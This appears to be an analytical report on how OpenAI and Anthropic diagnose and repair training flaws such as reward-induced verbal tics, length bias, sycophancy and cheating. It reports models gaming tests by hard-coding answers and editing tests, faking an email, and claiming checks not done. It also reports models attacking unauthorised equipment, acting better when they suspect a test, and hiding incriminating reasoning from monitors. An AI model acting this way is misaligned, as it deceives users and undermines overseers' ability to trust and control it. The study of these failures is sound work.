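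The habit's spread is also a warning about inoculation prompting, where the instructions that bring out the unwanted behaviour most strongly tend to protect best. The Nerdy prompt asked for general playfulness, and the part OpenAI published did not mention creatures, so it probably would not have kept the habit from spreading.

The habit then also spread through fine-tuning data. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes creature words more common in a model's answers, some of those answers become fine-tuning examples, and the next round of training makes the model even more likely to use the words. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 had. This is consistent with the loop, but OpenAI does not report training a version of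 GPT-5.5 without those examples, which would have tested the explanation directly.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking used creature words less often. For training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words. If the loop works as described, both changes were necessary, because the old examples would have stayed in the fine-tuning data without filtering, and the reward would have kept producing new ones if OpenAI had left it in place.

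The filter also had to separate verbal tics from ordinary uses of the same words. The search identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Removing every example that mentions a pigeon would also remove some legitimate text about birds. OpenAI does not say how many examples it removed or what share of them were harmless. The loss is probably small for a verbal tic, because few useful answers depend on words like "ogre".

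The repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress them. It also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction, for users who want the references. The model still has the habit, and only the prompt holds it back. OpenAI gives no figures for a later model trained with both repairs, so its account is stronger evidence for the cause than for the effectiveness of the repairs.

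### Length in health tests and open recipes

OpenAI has also published a correction for length bias in test scores. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes results on HealthBench, a test that grades answers to health questions against a list of criteria. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, even if the extra text makes it less useful. OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings, estimated how the score changes with length, and subtracted 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

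The length correction reverses the ranking of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 with answers averaging 4,222 characters, and GPT-5 scored 63.1 with answers averaging 2,904. After the adjustment, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7. Training on the uncorrected score would have rewarded the change that made the answers longer. Training on the corrected score would impose a fixed penalty per character, which has the weakness of all such penalties when length bias levels off.

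Developers of open models have published more about their training choices. Because the Olmo 3 team released its preference pairs, Blank and colleagues could trace a rise in the model's sycophancy to them. The team had already adjusted the pairs for length, so a team can fix one flaw in a dataset and still miss another. Researchers outside OpenAI cannot trace GPT-4o's sycophancy in the same way because the company has not released the ratings or the other reward signals.

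### Anthropic's tests for cheating

Anthropic reports how often its models cheat on code in some detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, includes two kinds of test. The first uses difficult problems from the training distribution on which earlier models had often cheated, for example by writing code that handles only the visible test cases. The second uses problems with no solution, so that the model has to either give up or cheat. The table gives the share of attempts that a classifier labelled as cheating:

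| Model | Problems that had led to cheating | Impossible problems | Impossible problems, with a prompt against cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 50% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 55% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 30% | 23% |

The Opus models cheated about half the time on impossible problems, although the first test alone would suggest that they no longer cheat. Haiku 4.5 cheated the most on the first test and the least on the impossible problems. Asking Opus 4.6 not to hard-code answers and to report unreasonable tasks cut its cheating rate by more than half. But when Anthropic gave it impossible tasks in graphical programs, it often found workarounds that the user had probably not intended, even when the system prompt discouraged them. In one case, it was supposed to forward an email that did not exist, so it wrote the email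 itself.

In the same document, Anthropic mentions building a training environment to teach Opus 4.6 to avoid sycophancy spirals, in which a model and a user encourage each other over many turns. The model had to continue a conversation that was already long and emotionally intense. This fix at least partly changes the data, since it adds new situations to learn from, but Anthropic does not describe the reward it used with them.

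The environment had a side effect that ordinary test scores would not show. In at least one conversation, the model wrote in its reasoning that someone might be testing it, and internal activity related to being tested rose at the same time. Anthropic saw one class of such activity in about 1 in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. A model that earns its reward while it suspects a test may learn to resist the spiral only when it suspects one. Anthropic does not report that this happened, but more realistic conversations would reduce the risk.

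Anthropic reviewed training on a larger scale for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), an automated system read summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of reinforcement learning. The clearest problem was confident answers that the model's reasoning did not support. In one visual puzzle, the model guessed B because the puzzle looked familiar, then told the user that it had checked how the diagonals lined up. A grader that checks only the final letter would reward this whenever the guess was right. The review also found occasional cases in which the model edited or deleted tests to pass.

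Anthropic presents the review as a guide to what to look for in the finished model. It does not link the listed problems to changes in rewards or environments, though some may have led to fixes that it chose not to describe.

Anthropic's sycophancy results also depend on the test. Opus 5 gave in more often than Sonnet 5 when users pressed an incorrect claim that the model had the information to reject, but in the research on sycophancy as a form of updating, Sonnet 5 adopted users' positions far more often than Opus 5. A company that trained against only one of these tests could make the other result worse without noticing.

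### Penalties for cheating in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made broader changes for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes improvements ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning, and says that training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions.

OpenAI designed one test to check whether those penalties carry over. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. It hid a second flag in the surrounding test equipment, which the model had no permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a substantial attack on that equipment in 55.4 percent of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the real problem 1.3 percent of the time. OpenAI had not built any training tasks to resemble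 this situation, so the result is evidence that the penalties carry over to a new domain.

Other results were less clear-cut. In a test with barriers such as access errors, Sol looked for a way around them in 64 percent of attempts and Astra in 19 percent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra had apparently learned to respect stated limits better than implied ones, though it often considered that the environment might be simulated.

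OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a drop of 53 percent. The monitor relied partly on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, so some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that was harder to see. This concern applies less to the hidden-flag test, where an attack on the equipment is an action that a program can record.

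A developer would expect a model's reasoning to become less revealing if training had penalized what the model wrote in it, because the model could avoid the penalty by leaving things out. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning, and it is still investigating why that reasoning is less revealing. To address a similar risk in small models, Wong and colleagues advise screening out samples when the monitor is a probe. OpenAI made all of Astra's changes at once, so its published account can't be used to compare screening with penalties, or the new pre-training data with the new grading.

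### Newer models that recognize tests

Outside tests of two models from November 2026 give reasons to be cautious about falling cheating rates. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), by a pseudonymous researcher at Goodhart Labs, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on about 10 percent of attempts across a benchmark of tempting tasks, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5.

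But Fable 5.2 cheated less when it was told it was being tested. In one environment where it did cheat, adding a sentence that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered its cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same sentence lowered the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a separate programming task with known loopholes. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. If the result holds up, developers can't judge a repair by its effect on obvious tests, because a model that recognizes them may do better there without cheating less in ordinary use.

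OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have kept some of the habits that penalties in its predecessor's training were meant to remove. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgement, presented alongside mostly negative reactions from other users. He describes the same gap between proxy reward and true reward as in the earlier cases, although OpenAI had spent more than a year repairing such gaps before it trained this model.

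### What the companies leave out

The table sorts the repairs OpenAI and Anthropic have described. "Not described" means the company has not said whether it made such a change or what the change was.

| Flaw | Steps outside training | Change to the data | Change to the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | New system prompt, then a rollback | Not described | Not described |
| Sycophancy before GPT-5 | – | Not described | Sycophancy score in the reward |
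| False claims of success in o3 | – | Impossible tasks added | Reward for admitting failure |
| Creature words | Personality retired, prompt instruction | Examples filtered out | Reward removed |
| Sycophancy spirals, Claude Opus 4.6 | – | Long, intense conversations added | Not described |
| Cheating before GPT-6 Astra | Monitoring of deployed models | New mix of pre-training data | Penalties for cheating |

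When the public had already noticed a flaw, the first steps were outside training. OpenAI gave details of the lasting repair in four cases. It changed the reward in all four and also changed the data in three. It relied on reward changes partly because it trains with many rewards at once, so adding or removing one is routine. The flaws often came from a reward that OpenAI had added for a reasonable purpose, such as learning from users' ratings or making a personality more playful.

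The companies say almost nothing about the options they rejected. OpenAI comes closest to comparing remedies when it remarks that system prompts have less effect than post-training, but it gives no numbers. The rejected option it discusses most is holding back the GPT-4o update, which was a release decision. For the creature words, OpenAI does not say whether it considered keeping the Nerdy reward and subtracting a penalty for the words, or retraining the scorer on matched pairs with and without goblins. Either might have preserved the playful style that users had chosen.

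The published results also compare each model with its predecessor, which usually differs in size, data and training methods as well as in the repair. The cases are a selected group too, because a company is most likely to explain a failure that its users have already seen. Companies could disclose more useful evidence without revealing their whole training method. For example, OpenAI could publish how often goblins are mentioned by two small models, one trained with the creature words filtered out and the old reward still in place, and the other with the reward removed and the old examples kept.
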